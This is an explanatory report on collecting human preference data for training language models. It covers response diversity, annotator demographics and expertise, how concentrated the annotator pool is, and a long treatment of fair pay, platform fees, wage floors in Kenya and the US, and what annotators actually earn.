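A reward model learns little about annotators' different preferences if the answers they choose between are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four answers are secular, a religious annotator has to choose on other grounds, such as length or tone.

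Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus a weight w for religious content. If neither answer in a pair has religious content, w doesn't affect the difference between their scores, so comparing more such pairs, or asking more people to compare them, won't make it possible to estimate w.

This happens often in practice. When the researchers drew four answers independently from one model, the set contained a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Making the model's word choices more random didn't reliably help. Asking for all four answers together, with the instruction to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling. The model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so one secular answer makes another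 less likely.

To test whether the variety helps training, Zhang and colleagues made three datasets from the PRISM prompts: one with independent answers from Llama 3.3, one with the original answers from 21 models, and one with the varied answers from Llama 3.3. GPT-4o simulated an annotator who always preferred a given value. Models trained on either set of independent answers hardly moved towards that value, while those trained on the varied answers beat their original versions in around 70–90% of comparisons. The gain with real annotators could be smaller, because the simulated annotator was far more single-minded than a person and GPT-4o also scored the results.

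The Community Alignment annotators saw three varied answers and one default answer in the first turn of each conversation. With this method, the model still determines which values the answers express, so annotators can't choose a view that it leaves out.

### Language, education and the word "delve"

The language of a project affects who can join and which answers they see. In the survey, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement in English but mentioned free access and saving time in Hindi. An English-only project would miss such differences. Anthropic's 2022 comparisons are all in English and PRISM's are 99% English, while two-thirds of Community Alignment's are in other languages.

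The effect of education is harder to isolate, because education is often correlated with age and fluency in English. Of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a voluntary survey, 89% had a degree and about three-quarters were under 35. If such a group prefers dense or formal answers, researchers can't tell from its comparisons whether the reason is education, age or the job itself.

There is only weak evidence for the popular claim that chatbots overuse words such as "delve" because annotators in Nigeria or Kenya use them more. The InstructGPT survey lists 22% of respondents as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American (four, four and three people). One was Zimbabwean, and none was Nigerian or Kenyan. However, about half the team didn't respond, and later models had other annotators. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined the public documents on six model families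 and found little about how companies select annotators or how annotators' backgrounds affect the data, so outsiders can't check the claim for most chatbots.

The claim that models pick up annotators' vocabulary also needs a mechanism. People who compare answers don't write them, so their choices make a word more common only if the model already uses it and they favour answers that contain it, perhaps for some other reason. InstructGPT's annotators also wrote about 14,000 sample answers for the model to imitate, which could pass on their vocabulary more directly. Some verbal habits may instead come from the requester's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what the model knew.

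To test the regional explanation properly, researchers would have to show annotators from several regions pairs of answers that differ only in the suspect word, and count how often the model uses that word before and after each stage of training. Until someone does this for a particular chatbot, the explanation remains a guess.

### Expertise

Annotators can judge tone without special knowledge, but they may not notice a false statement. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to reward honest answers but didn't expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers containing broken web addresses. The reward model seems to have learned a similar preference. In a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it made three confident mistakes, each time scoring a thorough-sounding but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance.

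Hiring more annotators with the same blind spot makes majority-vote labels less accurate. Suppose each annotator has a 30% chance of spotting a subtle error and otherwise picks the more polished wrong answer. One annotator will be right 30% of the time, but the majority of three will be right only 22% of the time. Majority voting helps when each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong.

Experts cost more, so some projects look for non-experts who judge as experts do. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Menick and colleagues relied on a "super group" of annotators who agreed closely with experts. This approach should work best when experts agree with one another. The case for using expert annotators still rests largely on such indirect evidence. A direct test would be to give the same pairs to experts and lay annotators, train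 a reward model on each group's choices, and compare the models on questions with verified answers.

### A few people doing most of the work

Anthropic's 2022 dataset contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, but Zhang and colleagues note that 28 people made most of them. Those 28 must have averaged more than 3,000 each, whereas the median annotator in Community Alignment made 67.

With so few people, chance has a large effect on the pool's tastes. Suppose a population splits evenly between the brisk and warm styles, and 28 people drawn from it at random do equal amounts of work. There is nearly a one in five chance that at least 18 of them will prefer the same style, which gives a split of 64 to 36 or wider. A reward model would learn this chance result as if it were a general preference, and a million more comparisons from the same people wouldn't correct it.

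InstructGPT's results suggest that the choice of annotators sometimes has only a small effect. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of annotators they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The difference is under three percentage points, so most of what the models learned wasn't peculiar to individual annotators. But the groups all came from the same screened team, with the same instructions and the same researchers answering their questions, so the test doesn't show how well the models would predict the choices of people outside that team.

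Enlarging the pool of annotators can also worsen results if one model must fit everybody. *PrefMoE* (2026) reports experiments on simulated movement tasks that increased the pool from 10 to 100 annotators while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Results fell sharply for a method with a single shared encoder, which had to represent conflicting standards at once. They held steady for a method that sent different kinds of preference to different parts of the model. The findings may not hold for language tasks, but they are a reason to check a reward model's accuracy on separate groups of annotators after enlarging a pool.

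### Which pool suits which purpose

Researchers disagree about whose preferences to collect. Some want representative pools, some want trained raters who apply one standard, and some want to keep each person's preferences separate. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as an open question whether to treat disagreement between annotators as noise or as signal. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right design depends on why the annotators' judgements should count. Annotators may stand in for the designers, provide evidence about a fact or about public opinion, or have authority of their own as representatives of the public. The table follows Coyne's reasoning and adds personalisation.

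| Purpose | Who should judge | Useful check | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a company's policy consistently | A small, trained team | Agreement with the researchers | Treat it as error and correct it |
| Establish whether an answer is true | People who know the subject | Questions with verified answers | Take a majority, if most are likely to be right |
| Learn what the public prefers | A representative sample | The sample's make-up and attention | Record the shares |
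| Let the public settle a disputed default | A representative sample whose decision the company accepts | The sample's make-up and attention | Apply a rule agreed beforehand |
| Suit each user | The users themselves | Whether past choices predict later ones | Keep each person's choices separate |

Trained annotators make sense when a requester can say what a good answer is. They can learn the hard cases and ask questions, and Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small partly to make this easier. The objection is that the company then sets the standard. Training may even teach annotators to suppress reactions that users would share.

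The case for representative pools is strongest on contested matters, where no expert can give the correct answer. Low agreement on these matters is not a fault, and discarding annotators is risky. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A requester may have good reason to remove such annotators but should check whether this disproportionately removes one group.

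In Coyne's view, annotators have authority only if they represent the population and the company agrees to be bound by their choices. A company that surveys a perfectly representative sample and then overrules it has collected evidence about public opinion but given the public no power. Kirk and colleagues add that people may prefer things that harm them or others, so even an accurate record of preferences doesn't settle what a model should do.

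Keeping each person's preferences separate would solve the problem of the 30% who always want warm answers, if a model can learn what each person wants. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested this on the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. Their reward model gives each user a shared set of weights plus a personal adjustment. On Community Alignment, the shared weights predicted about 67% of new choices, three percentage points better than the reward model they started from. Removing the personal adjustment changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though the 200 users had a median of 225 comparisons each. Adjusting the model to a new user after five comparisons made its predictions slightly worse.

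The method did recover strong individual preferences when the researchers built them into artificial data. When the simulated users often wanted opposite things, personal weights predicted 91% of choices and a single shared set only 52%. The failure on real data is therefore informative, but Eldagla and colleagues caution that the method could have missed weaker preferences, or ones their model represents differently. All the scores also used an existing reward model's representation of the text, which may lack the features on which people differ. And some choices may be too unstable to predict. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people who repeated their comparisons after three days picked the same side only 68% of the time.

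One project can serve several purposes if it asks annotators separate questions. Coyne recommends splitting judgements into dimensions and collecting each in its own way. For medical advice, doctors could judge accuracy, a trained team could apply the company's rules on emergencies, and a sample of patients could choose the tone. This costs more than asking one group which answer is better, and someone still has to decide how to weigh accuracy against tone.

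A requester that hasn't decided what its data is for should at least keep a pseudonymous annotator identifier with every comparison and send some prompts to many people. In Community Alignment, at least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts. In Anthropic's 2022 data, one unidentified annotator judged each prompt, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the 28 busiest annotators had similar preferences.

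## Setting a fair rate of pay

A requester can pay people by the hour or set a piece rate, a fixed sum per comparison. Piece rates make budgeting easier, but the hourly wage then depends on how long each comparison takes. A rate of $0.90 comes to $54 an hour if a comparison takes one minute and $5.40 if it takes ten. The effective hourly wage is therefore the figure to watch. It is total pay divided by all the time the work took, including reading instructions, training and waiting.

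### From a pilot to a piece rate

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit coalition of AI companies, universities and campaign groups. Its *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) explain how to set a piece rate. The requester first runs a small pilot under the conditions of the main project and records how long people take. It then divides the hourly wage by the number of tasks a person can finish in an hour, counting the time spent on instructions, training and checking their work. Once the main project starts, the requester keeps tracking times and adjusts the pay.

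The pilot should recruit participants using the same eligibility filters as the project. The researchers who wrote the instructions are poor substitutes for these participants because they already know the rules and will probably finish sooner than a newcomer.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of how long a comparison takes. Suppose times follow a lognormal distribution, a common skewed shape, with a true median of three minutes, and one person in six takes 4.5 minutes or longer. The median of ten pilot annotators will then usually fall between 2.2 and 4.1 minutes. A requester whose pilot came out at the low end could set its rate per comparison a quarter too low. With 50 annotators, the range narrows to about 2.6 to 3.4 minutes.

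A timer that starts when the first comparison appears leaves out the time spent reading the instructions, and one that runs through lunch overstates the work. Using the median time reduces the effect of a few long breaks. When a vendor sets the rate, Partnership on AI (2024) recommends asking the vendor whether its timed trial includes reading all the instructions, and how precisely it knows where its workers live.

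Fairwork, a research project that scores companies on working conditions, uses a broader definition of working time that includes eligibility tests, compulsory onboarding, applications for access to tasks, and waiting that the worker can't control. Paying for tests can add little to the cost of the data. If a 15-minute screening test admits one applicant in four and the rate is $18 an hour, the tests cost $18 for each applicant admitted. If that applicant goes on to make 400 comparisons, testing adds 4.5 cents to the cost of each.

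### A session of 40 comparisons

Suppose a requester wants annotators to earn $18 an hour, or 30 cents a minute. Each session starts with 20 minutes of instructions, followed by 40 comparisons, which took a median of three minutes each in the pilot. A piece rate based only on the time spent comparing would be $0.90 per comparison.

This rate does not pay annotators for reading the instructions. The median annotator spends 20 minutes reading them and 120 minutes making comparisons, so the $36 payment works out to $15.43 an hour. An annotator who needs 4.5 minutes per comparison takes three hours to earn the same $36, which is $12 an hour, or $10.80 including the time spent reading instructions.

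To give the median annotator $18 an hour, the requester has to pay $42 for the session. The requester could raise the piece rate to $1.05, or keep it at $0.90 and pay $6 separately for reading the instructions. The separate payment protects people who stop early. An annotator who reads the instructions, makes five comparisons and leaves would get $5.25 at the $1.05 rate, or $9 an hour. With the separate payment, they would get $10.50, or $18 an hour.

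The slower annotator needs 200 minutes in total, worth $60. A piece rate alone would have to be $1.50 per comparison to cover that. Another option is to pay everyone $42 and top up anyone whose recorded time entitles them to more. The average costs in this table assume the same spread of times as the pilot example and exclude platform fees.

| Method | Median annotator's hourly wage | Slower annotator's hourly wage | Average pay per session |
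|---|---|---|---|
| $0.90 each, instructions unpaid | $15.43 | $10.80 | $36 |
| $0.90 each, plus $6 for instructions | $18.00 | $12.60 | $42 |
| $1.50 each, covering instructions | $25.71 | $18.00 | $60 |
| $0.90 each, plus $6 and individual top-ups | $18.00 | $18.00 | about $50 |
| $18 for each recorded hour | $18.00 | $18.00 | about $45 |

Raising the piece rate to $1.50 costs the most and still leaves one person in six at or below $18 an hour. Top-ups bring everyone up to the target for about $10 less per session, because the extra money goes only to people who would otherwise fall below it. Hourly pay is cheaper still, since fast annotators don't earn a premium. Top-ups and hourly pay both rely on accurate time records, so the requester needs a rule for someone who leaves the page open overnight. The requester could automatically pay for up to, say, three times the median time and have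 a person review longer claims.

The requester should recheck how long the task takes whenever it changes the model or the instructions. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to read two answers of 300 words. If a newer model writes 500 words per answer, reading alone takes more than four minutes, and a payment of $0.90 comes to less than $13 an hour. Practice may make people faster, but it is usually better not to cut the rate in response, because annotators who expect a cut have a reason to slow down.

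Refusing to pay for rejected work also lowers the wage. If the requester rejects a tenth of the comparisons, the $42 session pays the median annotator $38.40, or $16.46 an hour. The Partnership on AI's guidelines allow non-payment only for obvious abuse or fraud, and Fairwork's principles allow unpaid corrections only if the original work was demonstrably incomplete or fraudulent. These limits are sensible for preference data because an honest annotator may disagree with the researchers.

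### Fees and platform rules

Platforms charge a fee on top of annotators' pay. According to Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast*, the fee is usually 42.8% for companies and 33.3% for academic and non-profit customers. For 10,000 comparisons in 250 sessions at $42 each, annotators would receive $10,500. A company would pay about $15,000 and a university about $14,000. Prolific also charges its fee on bonuses, and value added tax may apply to the fee.

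Budgets in older papers can be misleading because many projects used Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on September 30, 2026. Its *Pricing* page lists a fee of 20%, plus another 20% on tasks that ten or more workers completed. A requester that reuses an old budget on Prolific could pay more than twice the budgeted fee.

Prolific's rules also affect how to divide up the work. Requesters don't have to pay participants who leave before the end, so someone could read instructions for 20 minutes, decide against the task and go unpaid. A requester can avoid this by running the instructions and practice as a separate paid study. Prolific requires each stage of such a project to meet its minimum rate, regardless of the pay for other stages.

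On Prolific, people who fail a screening test must receive at least $0.14, which pays for about one minute at the platform's minimum of $8 an hour. That is reasonable for a couple of eligibility questions, but someone who failed a ten-minute test of judgement would earn the equivalent of $0.84 an hour. The requester should set the payment according to the length of the test.

Prolific also checks pay, but only against its own minimum of $8 an hour. It divides the payment by the median time participants actually took, so the result doesn't depend on the researcher's estimate. But half the participants take longer than the median and earn a lower hourly rate. If a study pays exactly $8 an hour at the median, someone who takes one and a half times as long earns $5.33 an hour. The check would also miss the unpaid instructions in the example, because the median participant could spend four and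 a half hours on the $36 session before the rate fell below $8.

Once a study is running, Prolific lets researchers raise its pay only if it has fallen below the minimum, though they can send bonuses to individuals at any time. To raise the rate for everyone else, they have to stop the study and start a copy. They also need spare money in their account, because Prolific sets aside only the original payments. In the example, individual top-ups for 250 sessions would cost about $1,900, or $2,700 with a company's fee.

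### Choosing an hourly floor

The worked example started from a target of $18, but a requester first has to decide how low the target may go. The most obvious limit is the legal minimum wage where the annotator lives. It often doesn't apply to crowdworkers, because most are self-employed, but a requester can adopt it voluntarily. The lower of Fairwork's pay standards requires workers to earn at least the minimum wage for all hours worked, after costs such as software and internet access, whatever their contract.

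NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, has published two different versions of its pay rule. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics requires researchers to pay at least the minimum hourly rate in the region where the annotators work. The conference's paper checklist, which Eldagla and colleagues reproduce, says the Code requires at least the minimum wage in the data collector's country. The checklist's version is far more generous when an American university hires people in Nairobi, but it would allow a Kenyan university to pay Americans less than $2 an hour. Paying the higher of the two minimums satisfies both versions.

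A living wage is meant to cover a decent standard of living for workers and their families in a particular place. The Partnership on AI (PAI)'s guidelines set the minimum rate of pay at the living wage for the most precise location available. PAI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* explains that DeepMind adopted the same requirement. PAI's *Transparency Template* (2024) asks project teams which source they used for the living wage and whether their rate allows for the time workers spend finding tasks.

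Fairwork also has a higher standard based on the living wage. On platforms, pay must not consistently fall below that wage after counting the time workers spend searching for, applying for and waiting for work. Under Fairwork's current principles, in effect since November 2025, companies must set piece rates by multiplying the hourly floor by a time estimate based on the typical worker, not the fastest. This is less demanding than setting a rate that covers the slower annotator in the example.

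Most living wage estimates assume a regular job. Arets (2025), in *Establishing Decent Pay Standards for dataworkers*, describes the Living Tariff, an alternative for self-employed people from the WageIndicator Foundation, which collects data on wages and living costs. The calculation spreads the living wage over the days left after leave and public holidays. It then adds taxes and social insurance, equipment, and the unpaid time spent on administration, training and finding customers. Arets presents the result as a protective minimum, not as a benchmark for good pay.

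Prolific sets a minimum of £6 or $8 an hour and recommends at least £9 or $12. The minimum was £5 or $6.50 from 2014 until Prolific raised it. The recommended rate is only a starting point for preference data, because Prolific's *Participants skilled at AI tasks* advises paying more to people who have passed tests such as choosing the better of several AI answers and justifying the choice.

A rate can meet all these standards and still be too low to attract a broad pool. Prolific cites research by Aksoy and Nevo (2025) on reservation wages, the lowest rates people will accept. It suggests about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 for those of 30 minutes. Many participants expect a higher hourly rate for a longer task, so a rate that filled a short pilot may not fill two-hour sessions.

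### Nairobi and the United States

The choice of pay floor matters most when the requester and the annotators live in countries with very different wages. The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, and some states require more than twice that. *MTurk and Prolific*, a guide for researchers from Purdue Learning Lab, a psychology laboratory, recommends paying between the federal minimum and California's.

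Kenya sets minimum wages by occupation and location. The Kenya Gazette's *Regulation of Wages (General) (Amendment) Order, 2026* sets an hourly minimum in Nairobi of KSh 161.34 for a general labourer and KSh 250.38 for a general clerk, before housing allowance. At 129 shillings to the dollar, these come to $1.25 and $1.94. The order doesn't list annotators, so a requester has to pick a comparable job.

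The Global Living Wage Coalition's *Living Wage for Lake Naivasha, Kenya* (2025) estimates a living wage of KSh 40,655 ($315) a month for Kenyan towns and cities outside the metropolitan areas. The estimate is for a family of five with 1.69 workers and basic living costs of KSh 56,762. A household with one earner would need considerably more from that person's job.

The monthly figure is hard to convert into an hourly one because the result depends on how many hours a month is assumed to contain. For overtime calculations, Kenya Law's text of *The Regulation of Wages (General) Order, 1982* treats a monthly wage as covering at most 225 hours. Dividing the $315 living wage by 225 gives $1.40, and dividing it by the 173 hours in a month of 40-hour weeks gives $1.82. Both are below the clerk's hourly minimum of $1.94, even though the living wage is 46% above the clerk's monthly minimum. The discrepancy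 arises because the order sets the minimum for people hired by the hour at about twice the monthly wage divided by 225. A requester that compares an hourly minimum with a living wage for a full month of work could wrongly conclude that the legal minimum is enough to live on.

| Floor | Who uses it | Annotator in Nairobi | Annotator in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage where the annotator lives | NeurIPS Code of Ethics; Fairwork's lower standard | $1.94 (general clerk) | $7.25; higher in many states |
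| Minimum wage in an American requester's country | NeurIPS checklist | $7.25 | $7.25 |
| Local living wage, for 173 paid hours a month | Partnership on AI; Fairwork's higher standard | $1.82 (estimate for smaller cities) | Varies by area |
| Prolific's minimum, applied to both countries | Prolific | $8 | $8 |

The choice of wage floor changes the lowest acceptable wage for an annotator in Nairobi more than fourfold, but in a US state that uses the federal minimum wage, three of the four floors are within a dollar of each other.

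Crowdworkers rarely have 173 paid hours a month. Suppose an annotator spends 35 of those hours finding tasks and doing administration, and pays $50 a month for internet, electricity and a computer. The other 138 hours have to bring in $365, or $2.64 an hour, before any extra tax, insurance or holidays. In a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers, WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) found that most earned the minimum for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and none of the women earned the Living Tariff.

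### Rates in published projects

Zhang and colleagues report unusually high pay for Community Alignment's annotators, who earned a fixed hourly rate of $28 to $90 depending on their country and education. The lowest rate was three and a half times Prolific's current minimum. Hourly pay also suited the work, because a single time estimate is unreliable when conversations vary in length and annotators write explanations.

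The scale raises a question of fairness within each country, because two people could make the same comparison and earn different amounts if one had more education. Higher pay may be necessary to recruit people with well-paid alternatives. But if the rates rose with education, as pay scales usually do, the project offered the least money to the less educated people it had the most trouble recruiting.

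*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid Prolific participants $14 an hour for a task estimated to take about 30 minutes. This is above Prolific's recommendation but below the $16 that Prolific cites for studies of that length. Participants had to build a profile from their own ChatGPT history, enter events from the previous month (the target was 30) and then compare answers to their own questions. At that estimate, each person earned about $7, so someone who needed 45 minutes would have earned $9.33 an hour.

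For its 2022 comparisons, Anthropic aimed to pay well above the minimum wage in California, where the company is based. This resembles the rule in the NeurIPS checklist, but it uses a state minimum that was about twice the federal one. The Mechanical Turk workers were paid by the task, so whether a worker reached the target depended on how fast they worked. A published hourly rate may be a guaranteed wage, an average or a target, and a requester should find out which before basing their own rate on it.

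### Should pay depend on where annotators live?

Suppose a project recruits annotators in Nairobi and Ohio. Each comparison has the same weight in the reward model's loss, wherever the annotator lives. Supporters of equal pay argue that annotators should therefore earn the same for the same work, and that a lower rate in Nairobi takes advantage of the scarcity of good jobs there. Different rates also give people a reason to lie about their location, which would be especially harmful in a project that collects comparisons to learn about cultural differences.

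Supporters of local rates point out that a dollar buys more in some places than in others, so the same pay gives people very different standards of living. At $18 an hour, a month of full-time work (173 hours) pays about $3,100, roughly ten times the living wage for a smaller Kenyan city. An American family on the same income could be short of money in an expensive city.

Very high pay could also distort the local labour market. A teacher or nurse might leave a permanent job for a project that ends after six weeks, and many applicants might spend hours on screening tests for a few places. The seriousness of the problem depends on the size of the project. Fifty annotators scattered across Kenya will hardly affect the labour market, but a vendor that hires thousands of people in one city might. The risk of distortion doesn't justify paying less than a living wage.

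Lower rates may also let a requester hire more people. At $18 an hour, a budget of $90,000 would employ 25 people for 200 hours each. At $4.50 an hour, it would employ 100 people for the same number of hours each. This assumes that the requester spends the savings on more annotators. If it needs only 10,000 comparisons, the work would take about 583 hours at either rate, based on the median times in the example, and lower pay would just save the requester money.

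The argument about jobs is stronger when a requester can choose where to recruit. If annotators in Nairobi and Ohio cost the same, an American company may prefer to hire at home, and the Kenyan annotators would lose the work. A project that needs Swahili speakers or Kenyan opinions doesn't have that choice, so it can pay American rates without the same risk to jobs.

Much of this disagreement is about pay above the floor. The Partnership on AI and Fairwork both set their minimums by location, and a requester can meet them while paying everyone the same higher rate. Local market rates, however, can be lower than a living wage. Appen, a vendor with more than a million contributors, says it bases pay on the contributor's local market and always pays above the minimum wage. Fairwork (2025) gave Appen 4 out of 10 and credited it with meeting the local minimum wage, but did not list a living wage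 among its reasons for the score. Arets argues that clients remain responsible for fair pay even in a low-wage market, and that data work has an advantage over other platform work because its customers are businesses.

Paying the same rate in every country costs a wealthy requester little when the collection is small. The 583 hours cost $10,500 at $18 an hour and about $1,500 at the $2.64 calculated for Kenya. A laboratory that signs $500,000 contracts can easily afford the $9,000 difference, but a university group in Nairobi may not be able to. A requester that varies pay by country should at least use a local living tariff as its lowest rate and explain the pay scale to applicants before they take the screening test.

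## What annotators earn in practice and what the law requires

An advertised rate usually covers only the hours that a platform counts as work, so annotators' effective hourly wage can be far lower.

### A week at an advertised $30 an hour

Suppose a crowdworker joins a project that advertises $30 an hour. In one week, the platform pays for 20 hours of tasks, and the worker spends another 15 hours on things it doesn't pay for.

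| Activity | Hours | Hours paid | Effective wage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within the time limits | 20 | 20 | $30.00 |
| Extra time on tasks that run past the limits | 4 | 0 | $25.00 |
| Work that the requester rejects | 2 | 0 | $23.08 |
| A task left unfinished when the project closes | 1 | 0 | $22.22 |
| Reading instructions and taking an assessment | 3 | 0 | $20.00 |
| Waiting at the computer for tasks | 5 | 0 | $17.14 |

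The annotator earns $600 for 35 hours, or 57% of the advertised rate. If the next project starts two weeks later, the $600 has to last three weeks.

This week is hypothetical, but several of its losses appear in Dzieza's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine. Dzieza spoke to more than 30 people who produce training data, many of them through Mercor. Most used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Many wrote rubrics and model answers, and some judged chatbot conversations. One copywriter's first project stopped after two days, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. A later, almost identical project paid $8 an hour less and required harder work in the same time.

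A shorter time limit can have the same effect as a pay cut. A retail specialist told Dzieza that the limit on each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. If a task takes six hours and pays $50 an hour up to the limit, the effective hourly wage falls from $50 to $41.67 and then to $29.17.

Some of this unpaid time is never recorded. A television writer who feared being removed for working slowly switched off the time-tracking software while reading instructions, and again whenever a task ran past its limit. The companies told Dzieza that they need such software to record hours accurately and to catch people who use AI to do the work. But a requester that divides pay by recorded time will overestimate the hourly wage if people hide their slowest hours. It could survey annotators anonymously about how long the work takes, or pay separately for reading time so that they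 have less reason to hide it.

In an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), a screenwriter describes being hired for and dropped from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". Journalists tend to hear from people with a story to tell, so we can't tell from these accounts how common the problems are.

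### What the Mechanical Turk records show

The most detailed measurements of crowdworkers' pay are about ten years old. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) used a browser plugin that workers had chosen to install, which recorded when they accepted each task and when they submitted or returned it. The data cover 2,676 workers and 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017.

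The median worker earned $1.77 an hour, and about 4% earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Workers often accepted several tasks at once to reserve them, which made each task look longer than it was. Correcting for this overlap raises the median to $2.11. Counting pauses of up to a minute between tasks as work then lowers it to $1.99.

The largest loss came from tasks that workers accepted but returned unfinished, for no pay. These made up 13% of tasks but 32% of the time spent on tasks. Hara and colleagues couldn't see why workers returned them, but confusing instructions and broken web pages are possible reasons, and a requester can fix both. Rejected tasks took up only 0.7% of the time on tasks whose outcome was known, but workers may have returned some tasks to avoid a rejection on their record.

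The 32% may be too high. Half of the returned tasks took less than 29 seconds, yet the average was over six minutes, so a few very long ones account for most of the hours. People may have opened some of these and forgotten them. But the researchers didn't count pauses longer than a minute, so they missed any longer search for work. Half the workers also recorded about six hours or less, so the median describes occasional users better than people who lived on the income.

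Requesters paid $11.58 an hour on average, over six times what the median worker earned. One reason for the gap is that this average counts every requester equally, even the busiest, which posted 405,709 tasks, and low-paying requesters posted much more work. The average also leaves out returned tasks. A survey of requesters could therefore show mostly decent rates even though most workers earned very little.

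Pay also varied by type of work. Tasks such as rating articles, products and videos paid a median of $8.94 an hour, compared with $1.26 for a category dominated by transcription. Of these tasks, rating is the most like making comparisons, so the overall median probably understates what annotators would have earned for preference data on the platform at the time.

### Surveys, and the Sama case in Kenya

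The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, surveyed 3,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries for *Digital labour platforms and the future of work* (Berg, Furrer and colleagues, 2018). The workers earned an average of $4.43 per paid hour, but also did about 20 minutes of unpaid work for each paid hour, which lowered the average to $3.31. Including unpaid time, regional averages ranged from $1.33 in Africa to $4.70 in North America, with Asia and the Pacific at $2.22. The survey predates RLHF for chatbots and covers many kinds of small online task. WageIndicator's small 2026 survey of Kenyan data workers, described earlier, is much more recent.

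The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combines a survey of 160 American data workers with 15 interviews. The union's branch for Alphabet workers ran the study with TechEquity, a campaign group. The union organises these workers, and people with grievances may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages may not hold for American data workers in general. The sample also includes people who rate search results.

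The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. The report's annual figure of $22,620 assumes paid work in all 52 weeks. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. At the median pay and hours, three unpaid hours of waiting a week would reduce the effective wage to $13.59 an hour, and eight would reduce it to $11.76.

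In a survey by the Communications Workers of America, more than half of the respondents who had an estimated time for their tasks said it was often too short to do the work accurately. A requester can check whether its own time limits are too short by comparing them with how long the tasks take in a paid pilot.

The best-known pay dispute in the field began with a January 2023 article in *Time*, Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter that detects such text, so they were not preference data. OpenAI's contracts specified $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance.

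Sama told *Time* that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, and that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for managing pay. The two ranges overlap, so the dispute is partly about how many workers reached the upper end. Even by Sama's figures, the price in a vendor's contract can be several times the annotator's wage. A requester that wants to control the wage needs a contract that states it separately.

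### Why some lawyers can earn $400 an hour

In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physics specialists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The $400 rate is nearly 27 times the median in the union's survey. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, citing another Bloomberg article, reports that a year earlier Surge AI had offered up to $1,000 an hour to start-up chief executives and venture capital partners, while Mercor's contract roles ranged from $20 to $185.

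Much of the spread in pay comes from what people could earn elsewhere. An attorney who bills clients several hundred dollars an hour has little reason to judge legal answers for $15. Few people can tell whether a model has misread a civil rights statute, and a laboratory can't replace them with more generalists. Millions of people can say which of two replies to an everyday question is clearer, and many of them live where wages are low, so vendors can fill those projects cheaply.

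The supply of educated annotators has also grown. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A degree therefore doesn't guarantee a high rate. Someone who has just lost a marketing job may accept much less than a practising lawyer because they would otherwise have no income.

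The highest rates are also the maximums advertised in job listings and a poor guide to what most people earn. Mercor's *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide* puts average freelance pay for training AI at $31 an hour in early 2026. An attorney who gets three hours of work in a month at $400 an hour earns $1,200, less than the roughly $1,900 the median worker in the union survey would earn in a month at $15 an hour.

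Mercor's own totals suggest that many people work short or irregular hours. Slashdot reports payments of more than $1.5 million a day in November 2025, and Dzieza reports that about 30,000 professionals worked through the company each week. If both figures applied to the same week, the average would be about $350 per person, or 11 hours at $31 an hour. The calculation is rough because the figures come from different months and a few highly paid experts raise the average. Even so, a requester that wants to know whether people can live on what its projects pay should look at weekly income as well as the hourly rate.

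### Employee or contractor

In most countries, the legal minimum depends on whether the annotator is an employee. An employee works under an employer's direction and has a right to a minimum wage and often to overtime pay. A contractor is supposed to run a business and negotiate a price, so these protections usually don't apply. Courts also consider how the work is done, so an agreement that calls an annotator a contractor isn't enough to make them one.

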